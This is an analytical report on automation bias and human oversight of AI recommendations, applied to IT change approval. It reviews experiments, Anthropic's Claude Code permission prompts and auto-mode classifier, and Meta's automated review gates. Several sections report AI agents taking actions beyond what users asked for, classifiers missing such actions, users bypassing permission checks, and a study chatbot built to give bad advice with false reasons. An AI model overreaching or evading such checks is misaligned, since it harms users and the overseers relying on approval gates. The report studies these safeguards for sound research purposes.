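Organisations often name an approver in the hope that someone who has to answer for a decision will take more care over it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this idea in *Accountability and automation bias*. Participants did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes recommended the wrong action, while other instruments gave correct readings.

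The researchers held different groups accountable for different things. People who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Accountability alone was not enough to produce this benefit. This matters because many approvers are held accountable for how quickly they clear their queue. On this evidence, an organisation that wants accountability to reduce automation bias should judge approvers on whether their decisions were right.

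It is less clear that holding professionals accountable reduces their errors. In an earlier study of airline pilots, *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling pilots they were accountable made no difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but this is a correlation, and it may arise because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more. The study still gives reason to doubt that naming an approver in a ticket will change how an experienced person works.

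In the Greek experiment, teachers who saw the algorithm as more responsible for its mark tended to correct it less. Making an approver formally accountable may therefore have little effect while she believes that the supplier or the data team is responsible for the score.

The drawbacks of accountability depend on what the organisation counts as a mistake. More checking takes time and can create false alarms. In the emissions experiment, people who spent longer caught more errors but also rejected more correct claims, though the time they spent was not assigned and may not have caused the difference. An approver who is blamed for outages but never for needless delays has a strong incentive to reject any doubtful change. To hold her accountable for accuracy, the organisation would also have to count the safe changes she rejected, and it rarely finds out which those were.

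### Warning people that the machine may be wrong

Many products carry a warning, perhaps because warnings are easy to display. The aircraft experiment included a version of this, describing some recommendations as coming from a source that had "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as coming from one that was still being tested and trained. The cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of cases with the well-tested source and 4.6% with the other, whether the source was an AI or a human. Among the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%, so the label had practically no effect on them.

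Kahn and colleagues varied the warning label and the correctness of the recommendations separately, so the label didn't help cadets judge whether a particular recommendation was right. The researchers treat the cadets' response as sensible, but heeding the warning would have meant rejecting good advice as readily as bad. Similarly, a sentence on every change ticket saying that the risk score may contain errors can make approvers more sceptical, but it doesn't help them judge which scores to doubt.

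Encountering the machine's errors helped participants no more than a label did. In the emissions experiment, half of the participants saw three wrong claims first, and the other half saw three correct ones. The two halves performed about equally well on the seven tables that followed. Participants who overlooked the early errors had no reason to become suspicious, so encountering them was a weaker lesson than being shown the mistakes.

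Beck and colleagues asked 1,230 of their participants about their attitudes to AI a week before the experiment. The more sceptical participants caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct claims. They were already sceptical before the experiment, so the result doesn't show that a warning could make people more sceptical, or that they would check better if it did.

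A warning tied to the individual case would reduce this problem. If the ticket showed that the organisation had made only two changes like this one, the approver would know which score to doubt and why, and would not have to doubt the others. Jovchevski and colleagues propose "defeaters" based on this idea.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to hide the recommendation until the person has made an initial decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two related designs in *To Trust or to Think*, one that made people wait for the advice and one that showed it only on request. Their 199 participants chose ingredients to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. As a group, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with simply showing a recommendation and an explanation.

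Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most from these designs. An organisation that introduced such a design for its approvers should expect complaints, and perhaps a habit of entering any provisional answer just to see the AI's recommendation.

Later tests support having people form their own view before they see the AI's recommendation, but they also show a drawback. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which showing a recommendation first increased reliance on it, and others in which people used the AI more appropriately and decided more accurately after forming their own view. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it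 was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer seems to have made them harder to persuade. The extra step did not lengthen the task.

Deciding first does not remove the effect of wrong advice either. The cadets always answered before they saw a recommendation, yet wrong recommendations still led them to change some correct answers. The pathologists had made their own estimates two weeks earlier, perhaps too long ago to remember, and still gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own.

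Reaching a verdict before seeing the label could add much more time for change approvers than for the radiologists, who had to read every X-ray anyway. A low-risk label is attractive mainly because it lets the approver skip most of the review. If she had to reach her own verdict first, she would need to do the full review, and the 9,000 low-risk changes in the illustration would again take 1,500 hours. An organisation could instead hide the label on a random 5% of them, which would take 75 hours. It would get an independent judgement on those 450 changes and learn something about what its approvers do without a label, but the other 8,550 would be no better protected.

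### Explanations and the cost of disagreeing

The experiments give little support to suppliers' frequent claim that explanations solve overreliance. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but are often not enough to improve their decisions. Very technical explanations can increase misplaced trust, and so can very simple ones, especially among less experienced people who know little about AI. The pathologists also saw explanations, including pictures of the cells that the AI had detected, but wrong advice still misled them.

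*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which a total of 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. Explanations did reduce reliance on wrong advice when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. They helped little when reading the explanation took about as much effort as solving the maze. A larger reward for a correct answer also reduced overreliance. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. The reward result also suggests that the small bonus in the emissions experiment did not settle whether money reduces overreliance.

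This would explain some of the disagreement that Ziadeh and Knoche found among other studies. People who can look at the highlighted part of an image or text can often tell at once whether the machine is right. When a prediction comes from a table of many variables, the explanation is one more thing to interpret. In several studies, extra explanations added to people's mental workload without improving their decisions. In one study, people noticed wrong recommendations more often when the underlying data came in categories instead of continuous numbers.

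An approver can check an explanation on a change ticket in a minute or two if it is as specific as "three of the last five changes to this system caused incidents", with links to them. A fluent paragraph about the system's complexity and the team's experience is easier to believe than to check. People can still make mistakes when a check is easy. The Greek teachers only had to count right answers, and many still gave the wrong mark.

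The effort of disagreeing matters as well as the effort of checking. In the emissions experiment, half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked a claim as wrong; the other half only had to mark it. Those who had to type rejected fewer claims and let more errors through, which Beck and colleagues present as a warning about how people cut corners. The warning holds for catching errors, but the same participants also rejected fewer correct claims, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. That difference disappeared in the fuller statistical analysis.

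The experiment suggests that requiring a written justification only for overruling a score would lead people to reject fewer scores, both wrong and correct. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. In the experiment, 4 of the 7 claims were wrong and each was worth a few pence, so participants faced a very different trade-off from an approver whose rare miss takes down a payment system.

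## Experiments with software developers and security analysts

The work of developers and security analysts is much closer to change approval than marking schoolwork or identifying aircraft is. They read a command, a piece of code or a suspicious email and decide whether to let it through. These experiments are still a substitute for studying change approval itself, because none tested change managers or members of a change advisory board, and none gave developers a deliberately wrong verdict on a change.

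### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes code and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the developer for permission before it runs a command. In "auto mode", a classifier (a second model) allows or blocks the command instead. In both modes, permitting a command is a small approval decision.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study for which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

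The testers blocked the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start of the session, so fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses. The decline looks like approval fatigue, but it may also partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since someone who clicks "approve" without reading gets there sooner. Anthropic doesn't say how the study chose when to show the dangerous prompt.

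Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the trial to justify a new default setting. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so approving a destructive command had no consequences for them. Developers protecting their own databases would probably read more carefully. The testers also saw no verdict from the classifier, so the trial measures how people handle a stream of routine requests, not whether they defer to a recommendation. Trust in the agent that proposed the command may have influenced their approvals, but the trial can't isolate that effect.

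The trial also has no false alarm rate for either side, and a reviewer who blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures from when the mode was new. In a sample of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier makes a quick first pass, then reasons about the cases it has flagged. The first pass alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 actions but blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. The catch rate therefore depends partly on how many interruptions Anthropic is willing to impose.

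### What the testers added to the classifier

The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, the testers caught only 6 (about 5%), well below their overall rate of 13.6%.

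The testers caught about 15% of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked. If they had done equally well on both groups, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 that got past the classifier. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance, so those 116 were probably also harder for people to recognise. The earlier illustration assumed shared errors of this kind, which appear here in measured data.

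A developer working on her own project might add more than the testers did. Anthropic found that in most of the classifier's misses on real actions, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting the project's history. A developer who made that request would know what she meant without having to infer it, as the classifier must. A hired tester on an unfamiliar project has much less of this knowledge.

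Anthropic's announcement advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves instead of relying on auto mode. These are the decisions that most resemble formal change approval. The advice is reasonable, but the trial provides no evidence that people who follow it will catch the errors.

### A short test with many bad requests

People sometimes do much better at checking an agent's actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day in which an AI agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, and another relied on a model's review. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting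 something, and reading private information.

The group with rules let 148 of the excessive actions through. The number of rules suggests that the group had 35 members, who would have faced 245 excessive actions in total, so it blocked about 40% of them. Yan reports that this rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than for people who decided on every action and 14.5 points lower than for the automated review, which puts those rates at about 60% and 54%. With only about 40 people in each group, the six-point advantage of human approval over automated review could easily be chance.

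A 60% catch rate is still far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's trial. In Yan's simulated day, participants should have refused more than a third of the actions, so they soon had reason to read each request. They had also judged example actions before they started. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among many routine ones, with no warning, which is closer to what an approver usually sees.

Yan's results also suggest that fewer requests don't always lead to better checking. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group using them approved more of the excessive actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the excessive actions still came back to them, and a person approved 133 of the 148 that got through. The designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why these participants checked less well. But an organisation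 can't assume that approvers will check more carefully just because they have fewer requests.

Developers who review code carefully may still approve an AI agent's actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of 202 developers, 105 of whom said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their AI agents wrote. Of these 105, 61% often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures are self-reported, but they are a reason not to use results for permission prompts to judge code review.

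### Reviewing code after an AI has reviewed it

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI's comments help a person review code. The researchers planted 48 faults in small programs, ranging from misleading documentation to logic errors, and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. Developers did a third of the reviews from scratch. They started another third from a review by ChatGPT, using GPT-4, and the rest from a review that identified every planted fault. The researchers had written the reviews that identified every fault, but told participants they were generated automatically.

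| Starting point | Issues in the final review (average) | Issues kept from the starting review (average) | Time (average) | Confidence, out of 5 (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.7 | – | 42 minutes | 3.5 |
| ChatGPT's review | 11.8 | 7.1 of 8.8 | 56 minutes | 3.7 |
| Complete review | 9.6 | 4.0 of 4.0 | 57 minutes | 3.8 |

The 24 manual reviews together contained comments on 484 different lines of code. The reviews that started from ChatGPT's comments covered 371, and those that started from the complete review covered 407. A typical review covered about as much code in each condition, so the totals differed because reviewers with AI help more often commented on the same places.

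Some of this overlap is automatic, because reviewers who keep the same AI comment also keep its location. But the developers who started from ChatGPT's review added only about 4.7 issues of their own, compared with 7.7 in a manual review. They may have searched less, or ChatGPT may already have listed what they would have found. Either way, a second approver adds less if both start from the same AI review.

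ChatGPT's comments did not help reviewers find more of the planted faults. The median review found 50% of them with or without ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT's comments identified 42% on average. A reviewer who kept all of those and found half of the remaining 58% would have reached 71%, though this comparison is rough because it mixes a median with an average. Tufano and colleagues think the comments biased the reviewers, leaving them with little to add. The faults ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people to find. In one, the program used base 8 instead of base 16 to write hexadecimal numbers.

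If the reviewers were biased, they mostly made omission errors. ChatGPT's comments led them to report more issues in total, but two outside developers rated the extra issues from ChatGPT as less severe than the planted faults, with an average of 1.6 against 2.2 on a three-point scale. The reviews that started from the complete list usually contained all the planted faults. In both AI conditions, the final review therefore contained about as many of the planted faults as the list the reviewer had received.

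Reviews that started from AI comments took longer on average, though the difference was not statistically significant, and confidence was about the same in all three conditions. Checking the comments takes time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in late 2024 in which showing reviewers AI-written fixes lengthened their reviews. Engineers said they felt they had to check the fixes before accepting the change. Meta then tested a version that kept the fix collapsed for reviewers.

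Tufano and colleagues warn that their experiment may have been too small. By their statistical model, ChatGPT's help could have halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted fault, so the finding of "no difference" is inconclusive. The longest program had 528 lines, and GPT-4 is now an old model. A newer model would probably list more of the faults, which should improve the final review, but it would not necessarily make people better at finding the faults it leaves out.

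They recommend showing the AI's review only after the person has finished reviewing. Developers may not like this order. In a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that developers generally preferred to see the AI's review first, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

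*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 participants as they reviewed code, some of it labelled as written by a language model. Such a label may affect how long people look at the code, but it gives only the code's origin, not a verdict that they could wrongly accept.

### Security analysts given a wrong all-clear

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. It routinely decides whether emails reported by employees are malicious. It is hard to tell from records of live work how AI affects these decisions. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a paper on an AI assistant in a working SOC, notes that the assistant's reasoning influenced the analysts, so they could not judge its accuracy independently.

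*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) avoided this problem by planting wrong verdicts. Bono works at Microsoft, which sells the agent he tested. The trial randomly assigned 167 security analysts to three groups, each judging queues of 25 emails. One group worked without AI, and another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons. The third saw neither but, without being told, received emails the agent had sorted to put suspected threats first.

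The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails available, so the researchers made up false verdicts. Each queue contained one harmless email marked "malicious" and one malicious email marked "not malicious". For the false "not malicious" verdict, they supplied a generic justification that suited the email. The group that saw the verdicts learned beforehand that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which matched the actual rates in the queue.

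| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts wrong, without AI | Analysts wrong, with verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Correct | 18% | 12% |
| Harmless | Correct | 35% | 14% |
| Harmless | Wrongly "malicious" | 48% | 54% |
| Malicious | Wrongly "not malicious" | 17% | 46% |

The false all-clear nearly tripled the rate of missed threats, from 17% to 46%. Put another way, it cost the group about a third of the catches that unaided analysts would have made. The false "malicious" verdict made no statistically reliable difference. Bono's summary that analysts were not "rubber-stamping" applies only to "malicious" verdicts. Analysts with AI spent more time on malicious emails, about 2.8 minutes each instead of 1.9. (The paper labels these figures as seconds, but they match the totals only as minutes.)

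This is the opposite of the result with the Greek teachers, who deferred more to an algorithm than to a colleague only when its mark was too harsh. Unlike the teachers, the analysts saved time by accepting an all-clear, and they were paid for speed as well as accuracy. Approvers with a long queue also save time this way, so Bono's result is probably the better guide to change approval.

The verdict may not account for the entire difference of 29 percentage points. Analysts who saw verdicts reached the false all-clear late in the queue, among a run of harmless emails, while the group without AI saw the emails in random order. A third group had the same order as the analysts with verdicts but saw no verdicts. Its results could have separated the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono compares error rates only for the other two groups.

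When the agent itself wrongly clears an email, the mistake could also be harder to catch than a planted one. The planted mistakes concerned emails that the agent had classified correctly, and unaided analysts caught 83% of them. An email that deceives the agent is more likely to deceive the analyst too, as with the commands that got past Anthropic's classifier.

The verdicts still helped with the queue as a whole. At the error rates above, an analyst with verdicts would miss about 0.9 of the five malicious emails, about the same as an analyst without AI, but would raise about three false alarms instead of seven. The false all-clear did harm, but each queue had only one, and the verdicts seem to have helped slightly with the other malicious emails.

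### Whether to check what the AI has cleared

Microsoft's product normally closes emails that the agent judges harmless without showing them to analysts. Bono defends this practice by citing the trial's evidence that analysts tend to agree with an all-clear anyway. He argues that having them review those emails therefore adds little protection for the time it takes. The same argument would support approving low-risk changes automatically.

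Analysts who saw the false all-clear still caught the threat 54% of the time. With the trial's planted errors, a system that automatically closed cleared emails would find about 70% of all threats. Having analysts check those emails too would raise this to about 81%.

Each queue had 20 cleared emails. Analysts spent about 1.8 minutes checking each one, or 36 minutes in total, and found an average of 0.54 additional threats, which is a little over an hour per threat. In Microsoft's own sample, about 12% of reported emails were malicious, compared with 20% in the test queue. At 12%, with the same error rates, each additional threat would take about two hours to find. A firm might well accept that if it fears that one successful phishing email could lead to a week of repairs.

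Low-risk changes take more time to check than emails for each harmful one caught. In the earlier illustration, even an approver who caught half of the harmful changes spent about 31 hours of checking per catch. Bono's argument for skipping the human check is therefore stronger for ordinary changes than for emails, unless an incident would be very expensive.

Skipping the check also produces most of the productivity gain that Microsoft can advertise. Bono reports that analysts found 6.5 times as many threats per minute when the agent made no mistakes, and 3.1 times as many in a test with more mistakes and more malicious emails. He attributes 83% of the gain in both cases to keeping cleared emails out of the queue, and the rest to the agent's verdicts and explanations.

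### AI help without planted mistakes

Other studies measure how much AI helps analysts overall. Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that analysts using Dropzone AI finished investigations 45–61% faster and were 22–29% more accurate. The study randomly assigned 148 participants to investigate two alerts with or without the product, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025). Bono's trial shows that people can be more accurate on average with an AI tool and still defer heavily to it when it is wrong.

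Task difficulty also seems to matter. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) describes a study in which people using a language model were better at spotting phishing and judging passwords. On harder tasks, such as choosing defences against advanced attacks, they sometimes followed the model's wrong suggestions. People may most need advice on these harder tasks, but they may also find it hardest to check there.

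Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared ways of explaining an AI's advice to 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Participants judged 65% of alerts correctly when they saw only the AI's confidence, 71% with a short written reason, and 78% with an explanation of what would change the recommendation, such as "if this address were not on a list of known threats, the alert would have lower priority". They judged 82% correctly with a confidence display and an optional written reason.

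These results fit the earlier finding that explanations help when people can check them easily. Rajhans also observed that novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically. But the sample was small, and the paper doesn't separate cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. A style of explanation could therefore raise accuracy by persuading people to accept good advice, without helping them reject bad advice.

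The freelance IT administrators in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024) were probably the participants most like change managers. Their tasks included working out how specific device policy settings would affect users and security, which is also part of assessing a configuration change. Half of them had Microsoft's AI assistant, and the trial measured their accuracy and speed. Measuring how they respond to a wrong recommendation would require planted errors. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) uses this method to study decisions about security settings. Its chatbot was trained to give bad advice and justify it with false reasons, such as the claim that modern practice no longer requires long passwords.

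## Records from approval gates in daily use

Experiments with planted errors show how people respond to wrong advice, but usually over a short session with little at stake. Companies that run approval gates have records of real decisions, sometimes hundreds of thousands. These records show how each change turned out under the process it went through, but not how it would have turned out under another. Companies also choose which changes a machine handles, so machine-approved and human-approved changes usually differ even before review.

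### Meta's winter freeze of 2023

Meta's code-freeze gate, which blocks the changes with the highest risk scores during sensitive periods, had its largest test during the 2023 winter holidays. Mockus and colleagues report that the gate stopped 16% of changes. Developers landed 42% more changes than in the previous winter's freeze, yet Meta had 52% fewer outages and spent 47% less dealing with them.

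Outages per landed change therefore fell by about two thirds (0.48 / 1.42 = 0.34). The gate probably didn't cause all of that drop. If the previous winter had had no gate and nothing else had changed, the new gate would have had to stop about 70% of outage-causing changes while holding back no more than 16% of all changes. In a test on past data, the same kind of model caught 60.8% while holding back 27.3%. But the previous winter had a freeze, so the new gate would have had to do even better. Some outages also come from hardware or unexpected traffic, which no check on code can prevent.

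Something else probably helped. Meta may have improved its testing between the two winters, or its engineers may have been working on less dangerous projects. The winter of 2022 may also have been unusually bad, so that the next one would probably have looked better whatever Meta did. Mockus and colleagues give percentages without counts, so it is hard to judge how much of the fall was luck. A fall from 250 outages to 120 would be very unlikely to happen by chance, but a fall from 25 to 12 would be less surprising.

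The rise in landed changes is also hard to attribute to the gate. If engineers proposed the same number of changes in both winters, the earlier freeze must have held back 37–41% of them. In the test on past data, Meta's older method, in which experts listed dangerous folders, would have held back 27.3%. Either the earlier freeze was stricter than that method or engineers proposed more changes in 2023.

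A freeze may postpone some outages rather than prevent them, because a change that the gate holds until January can still fail then. A fuller comparison would include the weeks after each freeze.

Developers landed 5.7% of changes by giving a reason after the gate had stopped them. That is more than a third of the stopped changes, so the gate kept out about 10% of all changes. The results don't include an outage rate for these exceptions, which would help show whether the developers judged the risk well.

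Meta (2025) later reported that during a partner event in 2024 it landed more than 10,000 changes that a full freeze would have blocked, "with minimal production impact", but it gave no figure for the impact. The two accounts are reasonable evidence that Meta could let most changes through in sensitive periods without an obvious rise in outages, but much weaker evidence that the gate caused the fall.

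### RADAR's low incident rate

RADAR is Meta's system for reviewing and landing low-risk changes without a human reviewer. In results from May 2026, Adams and colleagues report that it had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720. Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at one third the rate of other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate.

RADAR handles changes that were unlikely to fail anyway, so those figures don't show that it reviews better than people. Meta's 2023 test of its risk score suggests how much selection alone can lower the incident rate. The riskier half of changes contained 88.5% of those that caused severe incidents, and the safer half contained 11.5%. The safer half therefore had about one eighth of the incident rate, although both halves had gone through Meta's normal review.

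RADAR is more selective than that, because it applies a stricter score threshold to many changes and also requires its language model to rate every part of a change as safe. Such changes could plausibly have one fiftieth the incident rate even if a human reviewer would have done just as well with them. The much smaller gap in reverts also fits this explanation, because Meta built the score mainly to predict incidents.

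The denominator may also make RADAR's incident and revert rates look too low. Adams and colleagues divide by all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it did not land, some of which probably never reached production. If every incident and revert came from changes RADAR did land, both rates per landed change would be about 1.6 times higher. Compared with the rates for other changes, the incident rate would then be closer to one thirtieth and the revert rate just over half.

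Meta's experts examined every incident linked to RADAR and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, though the footnote reporting this is awkwardly worded. This conclusion is more relevant than the comparison of rates, but it is a judgement made in hindsight and covers only faults that had already caused an incident.

There may have been very few incidents to examine. If other changes caused incidents at the 0.17% rate in Meta's 2023 data, one fiftieth of that rate would mean about 11 incidents among 331,720 changes. A randomised trial would need about 700,000 changes in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of such a low rate. People would have to review one group, which is the work RADAR is meant to save. Meta could more easily send a few thousand randomly chosen RADAR-approved changes to human reviewers and count the serious faults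 they found.

Human review also has effects that incident and revert rates don't measure. At the time of the study, 59% of changes from RACER, Meta's AI tool for routine coding jobs, landed without human revisions. People may have revised many of the others to make the code clearer or easier to maintain.

Adams and colleagues also report that safety did not get worse when Meta relaxed a risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. But the revert and incident rates they cite combine all 535,290 changes from before and after the adjustment, so a rise in the later period might not show.

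They also say that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would be a reduction of about 77%. If they mean 3.3 times as long, the reduction is about 70%. Either reduction would be large, but simple changes tend to close faster anyway, and RADAR's changes don't have to wait for a person.

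### A randomised trial on Meta's riskiest changes

*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Meta on more than 15,000 code changes from the riskiest 5%. For a random part of them, the software added an expert reviewer and warned authors who tried to land the change without resolving the risk. Authors could bypass the warning by giving a reason.

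The extra steps led to more comments and revisions. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%. The extra steps were assigned at random, so selection bias is unlikely to explain the difference.

The trial's outcome is less convincing than its design, because a lower score does not necessarily mean fewer incidents. Authors may have made their changes safer, or they may have altered features that affect the score without fixing the fault. Still, the trial shows that a company can randomise part of a live approval process without slowing it much.

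### Permission prompts and plans in Claude Code

Claude Code, a coding agent, asks developers for permission to run commands. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of these permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes. Anthropic suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex.

As with change boards, the 97% approval rate is weak evidence of careless approval on its own, because most requests are harmless. Users may refuse many of the other 3% because the commands are unhelpful rather than dangerous. The trial with 1,053 testers is better evidence, because they approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw.

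The figure also leaves out commands that no longer produce a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule, a setting that lets certain shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% had a rule allowing any command, and 43% had one allowing anything that starts a general tool such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send data. These are apparently shares of all active users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks altogether.

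The people who still see every prompt may therefore be the more careful users. An organisation that measured only its approval rate would miss the commands that nobody was asked to approve.

Plans may get more scrutiny because they are easier to judge. A plan describes the whole job in ordinary language, so a developer can compare it with what she wanted. A single command may make sense only to someone who has followed the previous steps. Plans are also less frequent, and they arrive before the agent has done much work, so changing direction wastes little effort. Refusing a command partway through may leave the job unfinished.

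But a higher rejection rate for plans doesn't necessarily mean that people read them more closely. Rejecting a plan may be the normal way to ask for a revision. Plans may also contain more to object to, since competent developers can disagree about how to do a job but rarely about a command that lists the files in a folder. To compare how closely people check each, Anthropic would need to plant equally serious faults in plans and commands and compare how often people caught them.

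If approvers do scrutinise plans better, an IT organisation might ask them to examine the implementation plan and leave routine steps to automatic checks. It would still need to check that the steps match the plan. Advance approval can also go wrong when it is too general, as with the rules in Yan's experiment.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm done in manual mode and in the classifier-run auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database, for example, scored 7 for severity.

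Serious harm (severity 7 or higher) that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged automatic ones. Manual sessions had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of them seriously harmful. If the systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though both modes had the same number of seriously harmful sessions. Differences in flagging could also hide part of auto mode's advantage. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of sessions in each mode or the share it flagged, so readers can't tell whether flagging skews the comparison, or in which direction.

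The users and tasks may also have differed, because auto mode was optional at the time. Developers may have kept manual approval for work on production systems, where a mistake does more damage. They may also have used auto mode for longer jobs, where more can go wrong.

Grading by a model adds another uncertainty. If the grader misses the same kinds of harm as the auto mode classifier, it will overlook some of the harm that the classifier let through and make auto mode look safer than it is. Anthropic could check for this by having a random sample of sessions graded by people who don't know which mode produced each one.

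In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on some subscriptions, while large business customers still had to choose it. A study could compare harm in the same accounts before and after the change, using the business accounts as a control group. This would remove much of the effect of users choosing their own mode.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from another software company to show what happened to human review as AI-written code increased. The company's chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before the code is added to the main version.

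By April 2026, each active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The number of developers had also grown, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

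The shares alone don't show how much the amount of review changed. The table starts from 100 pull requests and applies the company's overall growth to the rounded shares, so its numbers are approximate.

| Kind of human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

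People commented on more pull requests than before, so they had not stopped reviewing. But approvals without a comment nearly tripled, and pull requests that no colleague reviewed increased about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while silently approving twice as many.

A reviewer may approve silently after reading carefully and finding nothing wrong, or because of approval fatigue or trust in an AI review already on the page. The company's records don't show which explanation applies. Hiding the AI review from human reviewers on a random sample of pull requests would show how much it influences them.

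He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. They describe the share that developers merged as essentially flat, but it fell gradually from 91% to 85%, which means the unmerged share rose by two thirds. Developers opened far more bug fixes, but they were not disproportionately likely to open one soon after merging an AI-written change.

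The lost human reviews may rarely have caught serious faults. AI reviewers may also have caught some of the faults that people would have found. Or the faults may still be there, because a revert records only a problem that someone noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss incidents and long-term maintenance problems.

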